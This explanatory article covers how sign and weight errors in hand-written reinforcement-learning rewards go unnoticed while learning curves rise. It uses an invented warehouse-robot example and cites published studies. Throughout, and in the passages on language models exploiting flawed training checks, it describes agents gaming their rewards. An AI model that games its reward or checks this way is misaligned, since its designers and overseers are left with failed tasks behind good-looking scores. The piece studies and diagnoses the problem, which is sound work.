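# Why sign and weight errors in reward functions go undetected when learning curves look good

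## Reward terms, returns and learning curves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. The score comes from a reward function, code that takes in what has just happened and returns one number. Very often a person writes this function by hand as a sum of terms, such as points added for progress and points subtracted for a collision. If a term has the wrong sign or size, the code still runs without an error message, and the score rises during training much as it would have with the correct term.

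### From single rewards to a learning curve

OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory tutorial, defines the standard terms. An agent acts in an environment, which may be a simulator or the physical world. At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, the environment changes, and the reward function returns a number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The tutorial uses "rollout" as another word for trajectory, though it is useful to reserve the word for a trajectory produced by running a trained policy.

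A single reward matters little to the learning algorithm. The quantity it tries to increase is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode:

R = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Many algorithms use a discounted version, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting has a stronger effect than a value like 0.99 suggests. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calculates the effect for autonomous driving, where a time step often lasts 100 milliseconds. At γ = 0.99, a reward 22.9 seconds ahead keeps 10% of its value, and a reward 45.8 seconds ahead keeps 1%. A collision penalty that arrives a minute after the careless turn that caused it therefore hardly counts. Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that has a natural end, partly because people do not judge outcomes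 that way. The learning algorithm may still discount internally, and OpenAI notes that practitioners often optimise the undiscounted return with an algorithm that uses discounted estimates.

The same policy earns different returns in different episodes because the starting state, the environment and often the policy itself involve chance. Training aims to maximise the expected return, which can't be observed directly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the mean return over a sample of trajectories is an unbiased estimate of it. A learning curve plots that mean against the amount of training, in episodes or time steps. A curve that climbs and then levels off is the usual sign that learning has worked. But every point on the curve is calculated with the reward function as programmed, including any mistakes in it.

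### The weighted sum

The usual hand-written reward is linear:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, some quantity that the program measures at every step, and each w is a weight, a fixed number that the designer picks. A feature multiplied by its weight is a reward term. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced a widely used driving simulator of the same name, gives a typical specimen with five terms:

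r = 1000(d_old − d_new) + 0.05(v_new − v_old) − 0.00002(c_new − c_old) − 2(s_new − s_old) − 2(o_new − o_old)

Here d is the distance to the goal in kilometres, v is the speed in km/h, c is the collision damage, and s and o are the fractions of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane.

Rewards that are weighted sums of terms are very common. When Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, eight author teams told them how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a linear function and then adjusted its weights or features by hand until the trained policy looked satisfactory. More recently, *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trains a simulated car on 50 times its progress along the route, minus 10 times its squared distance from the lane centre (capped at 1.5), minus 20 for being in the wrong lane, with further terms for events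 such as collisions. Outside driving, *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a language model that calls software tools. Its reward adds points for a correct and well-grounded answer and subtracts weighted penalties for cost, redundancy and the number of actions. The paper calls a weighted sum the simplest way to combine such components.

Linearity has a convenient consequence. Write F₁ for the total of feature f₁ over a whole episode, F₂ for the total of f₂, and so on. Without discounting, the episode return is

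R = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

and the same equation holds for averages over many episodes. Anyone who knows how much of each feature a policy accumulates on average can work out its average return under any set of weights, with no need to run it again.

Weights are hard to pick because the features come in different units. Knox and colleagues observe that researchers may resort to trial and error because they lack a principled way to trade one unit against another. A weight also can't be interpreted without its unit. The 1000 in the CARLA reward is less dominant than it looks beside the 0.05, because it multiplies distance in kilometres, so the car earns 1 point per metre. If a programmer switched the distance to metres and left the 1000 unchanged, progress would be worth a thousand times too much. The collision weight is harder to interpret. Knox and colleagues list damage as a number between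 0 and 1, in which case the worst possible crash would subtract 0.00002 points, which the car earns by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. *CARLA* gives no range for damage, describes the simulator's collision reading as cumulative impact, and attributes the trained agent's low rate of pedestrian collisions to the "large negative reward" they bring. These two accounts can hardly both be right, and the printed weight is not enough to determine which one is.

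### A warehouse robot with two possible errors

An invented example makes the two kinds of error concrete. A warehouse robot must drive 20 metres to a shelf. An episode ends when it gets there or when time runs out. The designer wants the robot to arrive, to avoid bumping into things and to spend little energy, and settles on these weights:

- +1 per metre of progress towards the shelf
- +10 on arrival
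- −2 per contact with an obstacle
- −0.1 per unit of energy

Progress is the reduction in remaining distance, so backing up and driving forward again earns nothing extra. The program counts one contact for every time step in which the robot touches an obstacle. There is no discounting.

That list is the intended reward, the function the designer meant to write. The coded reward is the function the program actually computes. It can differ from the intended reward in many ways (a term can be missing, for instance), but two of the simplest involve a single weight.

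A reward term has a **sign error** when it rewards what it should penalise, or the reverse. In the example, each contact adds 2 points when it should subtract 2.

A **weight error** is a term with the right sign whose size, relative to the other terms, produces the wrong trade-offs. In the example, someone has typed 0.02 instead of 2, so the penalty for a contact is a hundred times too small.

The phrase "relative to the other terms" matters in that second definition because the best policy depends on how the terms trade off. Suppose a rack juts into the robot's path, and driving around it takes 5 extra units of energy but avoids one contact. Under the intended reward, the detour adds an energy penalty of 0.5 points but avoids a contact penalty of 2, so the best policy goes around. Under the weight error, the energy penalty is still 0.5 but the contact penalty is only 0.02, so the best policy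 scrapes past the rack. The designer meant one contact to be as bad as 20 units of energy, but the code makes it as bad as a fifth of a unit. Under the sign error, both terms favor touching the rack, since contact adds 2 points and skipping the detour saves energy.

If the whole intended reward is multiplied by 10, the detour loses 5 points but avoids a loss of 20, so the best policy still goes around. Multiplying every weight by the same positive factor k multiplies every return by k, which leaves the ranking of policies by expected return unchanged. Knox states the rule as an invariance, in which rescaling the reward doesn't change the set of optimal policies. The factor has to be positive because a negative one reverses the ranking. To tell whether the size of a weight is wrong, a reader therefore has to look at its ratio to the other weights.

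Unlike multiplying the reward by a positive constant, adding a constant at every step can change which behaviour scores best, because it adds more to long episodes than to short ones. Knox notes that such a shift is safe when all trajectories from a given state have the same length, which excludes typical tasks with a goal or a failure state. The Farama Foundation's documentation for highway-env, a set of simulated driving tasks, forbids negative rewards because an agent that loses points at every step may do best by crashing early to end the episode. Another qualification concerns algorithms that clip each reward to a fixed range before learning from it. Knox gives the example of a reward function with −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal. If both are clipped to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes the same size as the reward for reaching the goal.

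An imprecise weight counts as an error only if it changes what the best policy does. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) varied the reward weights for simulated people performing arm movements. When the reward had no effort term, varying the distance weight across three orders of magnitude hardly changed the results, but setting the effort weight too high made the simulated person fail the task. For the robot, a contact weight of 1.9 would almost certainly work as well as 2.

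### How a penalty turns into a bonus

A sign error sounds like something a careful programmer would notice. In code it tends to arise from two lines that are each reasonable:

```
progress        =  1.0 * (old_distance - new_distance)
arrival_bonus   = 10.0 * arrived
contact_penalty = -2.0 * contacts
energy_cost     =  0.1 * energy_used

reward = progress + arrival_bonus - contact_penalty - energy_cost
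```

The third line stores the contact penalty as a negative number, and the last line subtracts it. Either step is a natural way to code a penalty, but together they reverse its sign. With one contact, the program computes −(−2), which is +2. The energy term is correct because the fourth line stores it as a positive number. Either convention works if the programmer uses it throughout, and changing one minus to a plus fixes the error here.

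Published code and documentation use both conventions and a third. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the Farama Foundation stores costs as positive numbers and subtracts them from the total. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mixes the conventions within one formula. Its collision feature is already −1 when the car crashes, so it has a weight of +200, while a squared steering term is positive and has a weight of −5. Someone who changed the 200 to −200, thinking that collisions ought to have a negative weight, would give the car 200 points per crash. In robotics toolkits, the sign is often set in a separate settings file. mjlab's *Rewards* states that "Negative weights produce penalties", and Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* contains a function described as "Penalize terminated episodes" that returns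 a positive number, so it produces a penalty only if the user gives it a negative weight.

Wording can also mislead. An older version of the Farama Foundation's page on Ant calls the control cost "A negative reward", although the formula beside it gives a positive number for the program to subtract. A programmer who took the wording literally and stored a negative value would reproduce the robot's error.

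A feature that measures a change will have the wrong sign if the subtraction is in the wrong order. The CARLA reward takes old distance minus new, because distance to the goal shrinks as the car advances, whereas its other four terms take new minus old. In an article about mistakes in reward functions, Knox and colleagues propose a progress feature with the order reversed. They define it as the remaining route now minus the remaining route one step earlier, all divided by the full route length L. They state that it adds up to 1 over a successful trip, but the intermediate values cancel, leaving (0 − L)/L, which is −1. The same older Farama Foundation page defines forward motion as position before the action minus position after it, and says the result is positive when the ant moves forward, when it would be negative. Both errors are in written descriptions, and nothing suggests that anyone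 trained a policy on them.

### What the robot does

The table gives the robot's behaviour at several points, averaged over episodes. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Progress (metres) | Arrival rate | Contacts | Energy (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Midway | 12 | 0.4 | 3 | 20 |
| Trained | 20 | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| Leaning | 5 | 0 | 150 | 50 |
| Careful | 20 | 1 | 0 | 35 |

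The first three rows follow the robot through an ordinary training run. At the start it barely moves. By the end it reaches the shelf every time, brushing against obstacles six times on the way. The "Leaning" row shows the result of much longer training under the sign error. The robot drives 5 metres, presses against a rack and stays there until time runs out, making contact at nearly every step. In the "Careful" row, a person steers the robot by remote control. It touches nothing, but uses 5 units more energy than the trained policy because the clear route is longer. The columns record only what happened in the warehouse, so the intended reward and both faulty rewards can be calculated from the same row.

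## How the return rises while a term is wrong

Training repeats a short cycle. The program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, computes the coded reward at every step and adds up the results. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions followed by a higher return than usual more likely and actions followed by a lower return less likely. The cycle doesn't use the intended reward, because that exists only in the designer's mind or notes. If the coded reward goes up when the robot touches a rack, training makes rack-touching more likely, just as it makes driving towards the shelf more likely.

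A rising learning curve is good evidence that the network, learning rate and simulator work together well enough for the optimisation to find behaviour that earns a higher return. But the curve would rise in the same way with a faulty reward as with a correct one, so it barely helps the designer tell them apart.

### The robot's learning curves

The returns of the warehouse robot follow from the table of its behaviour and the weights. For the trained policy, the terms for progress, arrival, contacts and energy add up as follows:

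- intended reward: 20 + 10 − 12 − 3 = 15
- sign error (+2 per contact): 20 + 10 + 12 − 3 = 39
- weight error (−0.02 per contact): 20 + 10 − 0.12 − 3 = 26.88

The same sums for every row give:

| Policy | Intended return | Coded return, sign error | Coded return, weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −1 | 3 | 0.98 |
| Midway | 8 | 20 | 13.94 |
| Trained | 15 | 39 | 26.88 |
| Leaning | −300 | 300 | −3 |
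| Careful | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |

With the sign error, the designer sees the return go from 3 to 20, 39 and then 300. The last jump comes from the robot pressing itself against a rack, though it could easily pass for a breakthrough. The intended return at that point is −300. The coded return is too high by 4 points per contact, which adds up to 4 points at the start of training and 600 at the end.

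The weight error has a less dramatic effect. The return rises from 0.98 to 13.94 to 26.88 as the robot learns to reach the shelf, but the robot also hits things six times per trip. More training will not fix this, because the trained policy scores 0.38 points higher than the careful one under the coded reward, even though it scores 11.5 points lower under the intended reward.

The careful run scores 26.5 in all three columns because it contains no contacts, so the contact term is zero whatever its weight. A programmer who tested the reward function on one clean demonstration would get the expected score and miss the error.

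### Why the intended return rises at first

In the sign-error run, the intended return climbs from −1 to 15 before it collapses. During that climb, the coded return rises by 36 points. Progress adds 18, arrival 10 and contacts 10, while energy subtracts 2. The three correct terms (progress, arrival and energy) therefore account for 26 of the 36 points. An untrained robot has most to gain from learning to drive, which is also what the designer wants. Once it covers all 20 metres and arrives every time, progress and arrival can add no more, and the contact term becomes the main source of further gains.

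An early comparison of the two returns would show close agreement, with a correlation of 0.99 across the first three policies. Adding the leaning policy changes the correlation to −0.99.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. The term usually refers to behaviour that scores well on the coded reward (the "proxy reward" in the literature) and badly on the intended one (the "true reward"). Their definition requires the two rewards to correlate across the states and actions that some ordinary "base policy" visits. Hacking occurs when training on the coded reward produces a policy with a lower intended return than the base policy had. They add that a reward with its sign reversed throughout arguably falls outside the definition, because it was never a reasonable proxy. Such a reward would also be easier to catch, since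 the robot would never go near the shelf, whereas one reversed term among three correct ones leaves most of the behaviour looking right.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the intended return can rise and then fall during training. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The set of all achievable frequencies forms a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and corners, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the coded return fastest. If the coded and intended directions are less than 90 degrees apart, and the starting policy lies inside the solid, the first stretch of the path is certain to raise both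 returns. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face, and the intended return may then fall. A slightly larger angle between the two rewards can also send the path to a different corner, so a small change in the reward may produce a completely different final policy.

To measure how often the intended return falls after rising, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments and pairs of random reward functions, then blended each pair in varying proportions to get coded rewards at different distances from the intended one. The intended return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which suggests that the pattern is common but doesn't occur in most cases. That figure can't be used as a failure rate for hand-written rewards, because these rewards were random and the environments were small enough to solve almost exactly.

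The paper also derives a stopping rule, which halts training when the coded return gained per unit of change in behaviour drops below a threshold. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the intended reward, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of that reward, depending on the environment. The rule also needs an upper bound on the angle between the coded and intended rewards, and a designer who doesn't know that a sign is wrong is likely to set that bound too low.

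### One number for several terms

Adding the terms together discards information even when the reward is correct. Under the intended reward, the robot's contact penalty grows from 2 points before training to 12 after, yet the total still rises by 16 because gains in progress and arrival outweigh the added penalty. A designer couldn't tell from the curve that collisions had increased sixfold.

The same total can also come from different behaviour. With the sign error, the trained policy earns 39 points by reaching the shelf. A robot that never arrived, but drove 5 metres, averaged 19.5 contacts and used 50 units of energy, would also earn 5 + 39 − 5 = 39 points. Separate counts of arrivals and contacts, or a breakdown of the return by term, would distinguish the two.

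### Bonuses that grow with the length of the episode

Designers often add a small reward at every step to encourage useful behavior such as moving. The amount looks harmless because the code gives it per step, but the return sums it over the whole episode.

Suppose the robot's time limit is 160 steps and a careful trip takes 40. The designer adds 0.3 points for every step in which the robot moves. The careful trip now earns 12 extra points, for a total of 38.5. A robot that circles near its starting point until time runs out collects 48 points and loses about 5 for energy, for a total of about 43. Circling now earns more than the careful trip, so the learning curve rises as the robot learns to circle for longer.

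*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of what it calls "reward flooding" in DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the reward functions, all written by a language model, gave the agent 0.02 points for every forward step. Twenty-five steps therefore added half a point, and nothing stopped the agent from taking many more. The agent accumulated a high return by walking in circles but completed the task in only about 5% of episodes. Agents with no added bonuses succeeded in 2.3% of episodes, and agents with a reward designed and tuned by hand succeeded in all of them.

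This is a weight error, since moving forward is useful but the bonus is too large relative to the reward for finishing. A smaller bonus might have fixed it, but changing the form of the term is a more robust repair. Wang and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that an added reward does not alter the optimal policy if it equals the change in some score attached to the state, with the later score multiplied by the discount factor. The robot's progress term has this form, so it cannot add up to more than 20 points, however long the robot drives. Giving a bonus only once per milestone also stops the accumulation, although Wang and colleagues caution that it can still change which trajectories score best.

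### Normalised and clipped rewards

Many training programs rescale rewards to a range that suits the learning algorithm. Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't create or fix an error, but it hides the rewards' original size, which might have been a clue.

Rescaling the robot's first three returns so that each run starts at 0 and ends at 1 gives these curves:

| Policy | Intended | Sign error | Weight error |
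|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midway | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Trained | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With ordinary random variation between runs, nobody could tell which curve belongs to the correct reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation of recent rewards has a similar effect. Suppose the robot advances half a metre per step, touches something on one step in four, and uses negligible energy. With a contact penalty of 2, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.87, and the penalty becomes 2.31 after division. If someone types 200 instead of 2, the standard deviation is 86.6 and the penalty again becomes 2.31, but the reward for half a metre of progress falls from 0.58 to 0.006. Rescaling leaves the wrong trade-off unchanged while making the penalty look normal in the logs. Recording the return before rescaling it avoids this problem.

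Some methods also subtract an average. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) shifts the coded reward so that a reference policy averages zero, then divides by its standard deviation. This is safe because episodes in the paper's mathematical setting never end. Where episodes can end early, subtracting an average may change which policy is best.

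Clipping is riskier than rescaling because it changes the ratios between rewards. Suppose the robot can reach its shelf only by squeezing past some crates, touching them for three steps. Ignoring progress and energy, the intended reward is 10 points for arrival minus 6 for contact, so the robot should go in and gain 4 points. If the program clips each step's reward to between −1 and 1, arrival adds 1 point and the three contacts subtract 3. Going in now loses 2 points, so the robot stops short of the shelf. Reading the reward function would not reveal this weight error, because the weights written there are correct and the clipping changes their effect.

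Clipping can also hide an existing weight error. A penalty of 2 and a mistyped penalty of 200 both become 1, so the mistake does no damage until someone removes the clipping or reuses the reward elsewhere. Clipping doesn't fix sign errors, since a collision penalty entered as +2 becomes +1 and the robot still earns points for every collision.

### No reference level on the axis

Learning curves usually don't mark the score a good policy should reach. The robot's maximum is easy to calculate. Twenty metres of progress and one arrival are worth 30 points, and the other two terms can only subtract, so no policy can score more than 30 under the intended reward. The sign-error run reaches 39, which would be impossible if the code were right. A horizontal line at 30 would have exposed this error well before the robot started leaning on racks. The line would not catch the weight error, because that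 run's return of 26.88 is below 30.

An odd reward level doesn't always mean a harmful error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a coded reward that equals the intended one plus a constant. Its values are all wrong, but it ranks outputs exactly as the intended reward does, so choosing the highest-scoring output does no harm. The example is about scoring complete outputs, not adding a constant at every step of an episode.

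### When the error does show in the curve

Some errors, such as those that make episodes end early, change the curve enough for an attentive designer to notice. Suppose contact with an obstacle now ends the robot's episode, and the time penalty is set to 1 per step instead of 0.01. The careful trip scores 26.5 − 40 = −13.5. Driving straight into the nearest obstacle takes three steps and scores about 1.5 − 2 − 3 = −3.5, so the robot learns to crash. The curve still looks healthy as it climbs from around −160, the return for a robot that wanders until time runs out. But the return never gets above zero, and average episode length drops from 160 steps to 3. That drop is easy to notice because training software often logs episode length beside the return.

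Other errors block learning partway. If the contact weight were +0.1, a small sign error, the leaning policy would score 15 points and the trained one 27.6. Reaching the shelf would still be the better choice, but training might get stuck at the rack. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses this situation for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy as described at the start of this section. It shows that a bad output can slow learning even when its coded reward is lower than the best output's. It only has to score above the starting policy's average, because the policy may then stall near it. If that happened, the robot's curve would rise from 1.1 to 15 and flatten out, and a designer who knew that a successful trip earns well over 20 points would look for the cause.

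Even when a reward error makes the training curve collapse, developers can misdiagnose it. *What Broke & Why* describes a tool-using language model whose reward and accuracy rose together at first. By step 1000 the reward was about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions the model answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The training score collapsed at step 1302. The developers blamed answers cut off at the length limit and doubled the limit, but the score collapsed again at step 1416. They concluded that the fault lay in the structure of the reward, which was a linear sum. Nothing in the reward curve had pointed to this fault for roughly the first 1300 steps.

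### Sudden falls in more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study of what happens when more capable agents train on faulty rewards. It uses four simulated tasks: controlling automated cars in highway traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. None of its nine faulty rewards reverses the sign of a term. Four have a wrong weight, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Four measure the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and one measures speed on only part of the road.

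Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the coded reward and then scored it on the intended one. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, over two to four orders of magnitude. Larger networks tended to earn a higher coded return and a lower intended one. The intended return dropped in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it dropped suddenly at some network size, which they call a phase transition.

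In the clearest example, agents controlled automated cars joining a highway from a ramp. The intended reward was for short commuting times, but the coded reward was for high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic a little, while agents with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people in the stopped cars never got to work. A designer who replaced a small network with a larger one would have seen the return improve.

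Wrong weights did less damage than the other faults, at least as network size increased. Only one of the four weight errors, the weak penalty for lane changes, lowered the intended return. Too small a penalty for acceleration did no harm, and neither did too little weight on health in the COVID task. The fourth case, Riverraid, is less reassuring than it looks in the paper's summary. Its coded reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks didn't lower the intended return, but longer training did, after an initial period in which both returns rose. Nine cases are too few to give a rate, but as in the robot example, a weight error may be harmless at one amount of training and harmful at another.

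Pan and colleagues also tested whether the failures happened only because the faulty rewards were weakly related to the intended ones. They computed the correlation between coded and intended returns over 30 trajectories, once for a policy from the first 1% of training and once for the policy with the highest coded return. The correlation was lower after training but usually still strongly positive, including where hacking occurred. It was negative only in the highway-merging task where speed replaced commuting time in the reward. Most of the faulty rewards would therefore have passed a check that they broadly agreed with the intended ones.

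Since a sudden fall gives little warning, they tested whether software could recognise a bad policy without access to the intended reward. Each detector started from a trusted policy, usually a small network whose behaviour people had judged acceptable, and measured how far an unknown policy's action probabilities departed from it. They scored each detector by how often it would give a random problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, and each detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one task. The better detectors did comparatively well on the two tasks with wrong weights, scoring 81.0% and 88.9%, but the samples were small. The first task had seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so 81.0% means that the detector ordered 17 of them correctly.

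### What later experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues reused three of these tasks to compare training on the coded reward with doing no further training. The table gives the median intended return over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on coded reward | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
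| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In every task, training on the faulty reward produced a worse policy than the one it was meant to improve, by a factor of about 25 in traffic. Most of these rewards again measure the wrong quantity. The COVID reward comes closest to a weight error, because omitting the political cost is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty when the policy visits states and actions that the base policy rarely visits. With a well-chosen penalty, the traffic result improved to −1.15 and the glucose result to −47.6, both better than the base policy's. However, they chose the penalty strength for those figures using the intended reward, which a designer with an undetected error doesn't have in usable form. Liu and colleagues train the policy against the worst reward function that would still have a given correlation with the coded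 one, and report better worst-case returns than the earlier method. Both approaches limit the damage from an unknown error without locating it, although Liu and colleagues' version for linear rewards does list the feature weights that would hurt the policy most.

Research on language models has since produced many more curves like this, mostly from faults other than a wrong sign or weight. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the share of a model's solutions that passed the flawed check used in training rose to 0.86, while the share that passed a stricter check peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

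A flawed reward does not always lead to such a collapse. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight models on an exploitable reward, and only two learned to exploit it during reinforcement learning. When the models were first trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), all of them began to exploit the reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the intended return can change in four ways as optimisation increases: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

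It is hard to predict which of these a given run will produce. *SimHack* (2026) tries to forecast, before training starts, when a language model will begin to exploit its reward. A higher initial rate of exploitation did not necessarily mean an earlier onset. A model that hardly ever exploited its reward at first could discover the exploit during training and quickly come to use it more, and the onset for the same starting model varied widely with the training settings.

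## Evaluating a policy on the reward it was trained on

Before relying on a trained policy, developers usually test it under new conditions. They may change the random seed (the number a program uses to generate chance events, such as starting positions) or run the policy in environments held out of training. These tests show whether the policy learned something general or only memorised its training conditions. But if developers score the policy with the coded reward, they can't tell whether that reward is right, because any mistake in it affects the test as much as the training.

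Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot tests the sign-error policy in ten warehouses with new rack positions. The robot drives five metres, finds a rack and leans on it, just as it did in training. It averages 145 contacts instead of 150, so it scores 290 instead of 300. This drop of about 3% looks like excellent generalisation, and in a sense it is. The robot has learned to find a rack and lean on it in warehouses it wasn't trained in, but its return under the intended reward is −290.

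More test episodes don't help either. Running 10,000 episodes instead of 100 only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong number.

### Comparing two versions of a reward

When designers revise a reward, they can't tell whether the new version is better by training a policy on each version and comparing the returns, because the returns are on different scales. This is why the robot's trained policy could score 15, 26.88 or 39 for identical behaviour.

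Comparing returns can even make a repair look like a failure. Suppose the designer corrects the sign error and retrains, and the robot learns the careful route. The return falls from 300 to 26.5. Multiplying every weight by 10 would raise the return for the same behaviour to 265 without changing which policy is best, so the size of a return doesn't measure the quality of the reward.

Scoring both policies with the same reward puts them on one scale, but the winner depends on which reward the designer picks. The leaning policy beats the careful one by 300 to 26.5 under the reward with the sign error, but loses by −300 to 26.5 under the corrected reward. This reversal will happen whenever training succeeds, because each policy scores best on the reward it was trained on. A fair comparison needs a measure separate from both rewards. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*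 (2025) compares agents trained on different rewards by how many time steps they keep a simulated power grid running and how many episodes they complete. The choice of reward made little difference on those measures.

*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing between rewards by taking one policy known to be good and one known to be bad, estimating the return of each under every candidate reward, and preferring the reward that separates the two most clearly. This is better than comparing raw returns because the labels "good" and "bad" add some outside information. However, the paper's test on Lunar Lander, a simple simulated landing task, chose the reward by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ but ignores which is higher. A reward with all its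 signs reversed would separate the policies just as well. The difference in average return would normally reveal the reversal, but the paper standardises the returns first, and every average it reports is zero to within rounding error.

### Tuning the reward to one algorithm

In practice, most designers look at more than the return. They train a policy, watch what it does, adjust the weights and try again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two US universities who had all designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had used trial and error on their latest one. To judge each attempt, 18 watched the agent after training, 15 plotted a performance metric, 6 plotted the return from the reward function they were changing, and 2 scored example trajectories. Respondents could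 choose several answers, so the six who plotted that return may also have used other checks.

The survey is more than three years old. Two later papers describe the same habit, though neither gives a new count. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) states that most practitioners still adjust rewards by trial and error, and *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* attributes polished results in its field to "extensive, unintuitive trial-and-error".

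*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions, trains policies on them and revises the code. In one run on a simulated button-pressing task, the model wrote eight rewards, and the resulting policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. That system keeps the reward whose policy does best on the task, so it doesn't compare the returns that policies earn under their own rewards. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the paper suggests that later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

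Adjusting weights until the behaviour looks right can leave a wrong weight undetected, because the behaviour depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) warn in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that judging rewards by the policies they produce mixes up flaws in the reward with flaws from other sources. Suppose the robot's designer starts with the correct penalty of 2 per contact, but the first algorithm explores clumsily, hits a lot of racks early on and learns to stay still. The designer cuts the penalty to 0.02, and the robot starts driving. It happens to learn the careful route and never discovers that scraping past the racks would now score slightly higher, so the designer keeps the new weight. Later, a colleague switches to a better algorithm, which finds the higher score, and the robot begins scraping the racks.

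### The Hungry Thirsty experiments

Booth and colleagues call this problem reward overfitting. A reward function is overfit to a training setup if it beats some alternative in that setup but loses to the same alternative across a wider range of setups. A setup consists of an environment, an algorithm and the algorithm's hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate).

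The study used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another, with walls blocking some paths. The agent has 200 steps, and at each step it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which then returns with 10% probability at each step. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back.

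A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The task metric, the number of steps without hunger, corresponds to the reward [0, 0, 1, 1].

For the first experiment, they gave each of the four numbers one of nine values from −1 to 1 and removed some combinations that obviously made drinking forever the best policy. That left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and counted the steps without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes. They then changed one hyperparameter, repeated the training and checked whether the same reward functions still performed best. A second experiment used 107 reward functions that people had written and compared Q-learning with three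 neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN.

The table shows how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means reversed rankings.

| Setups compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
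| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the better of two reward functions at a discount factor of 0.99 is also better at 0.8 only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

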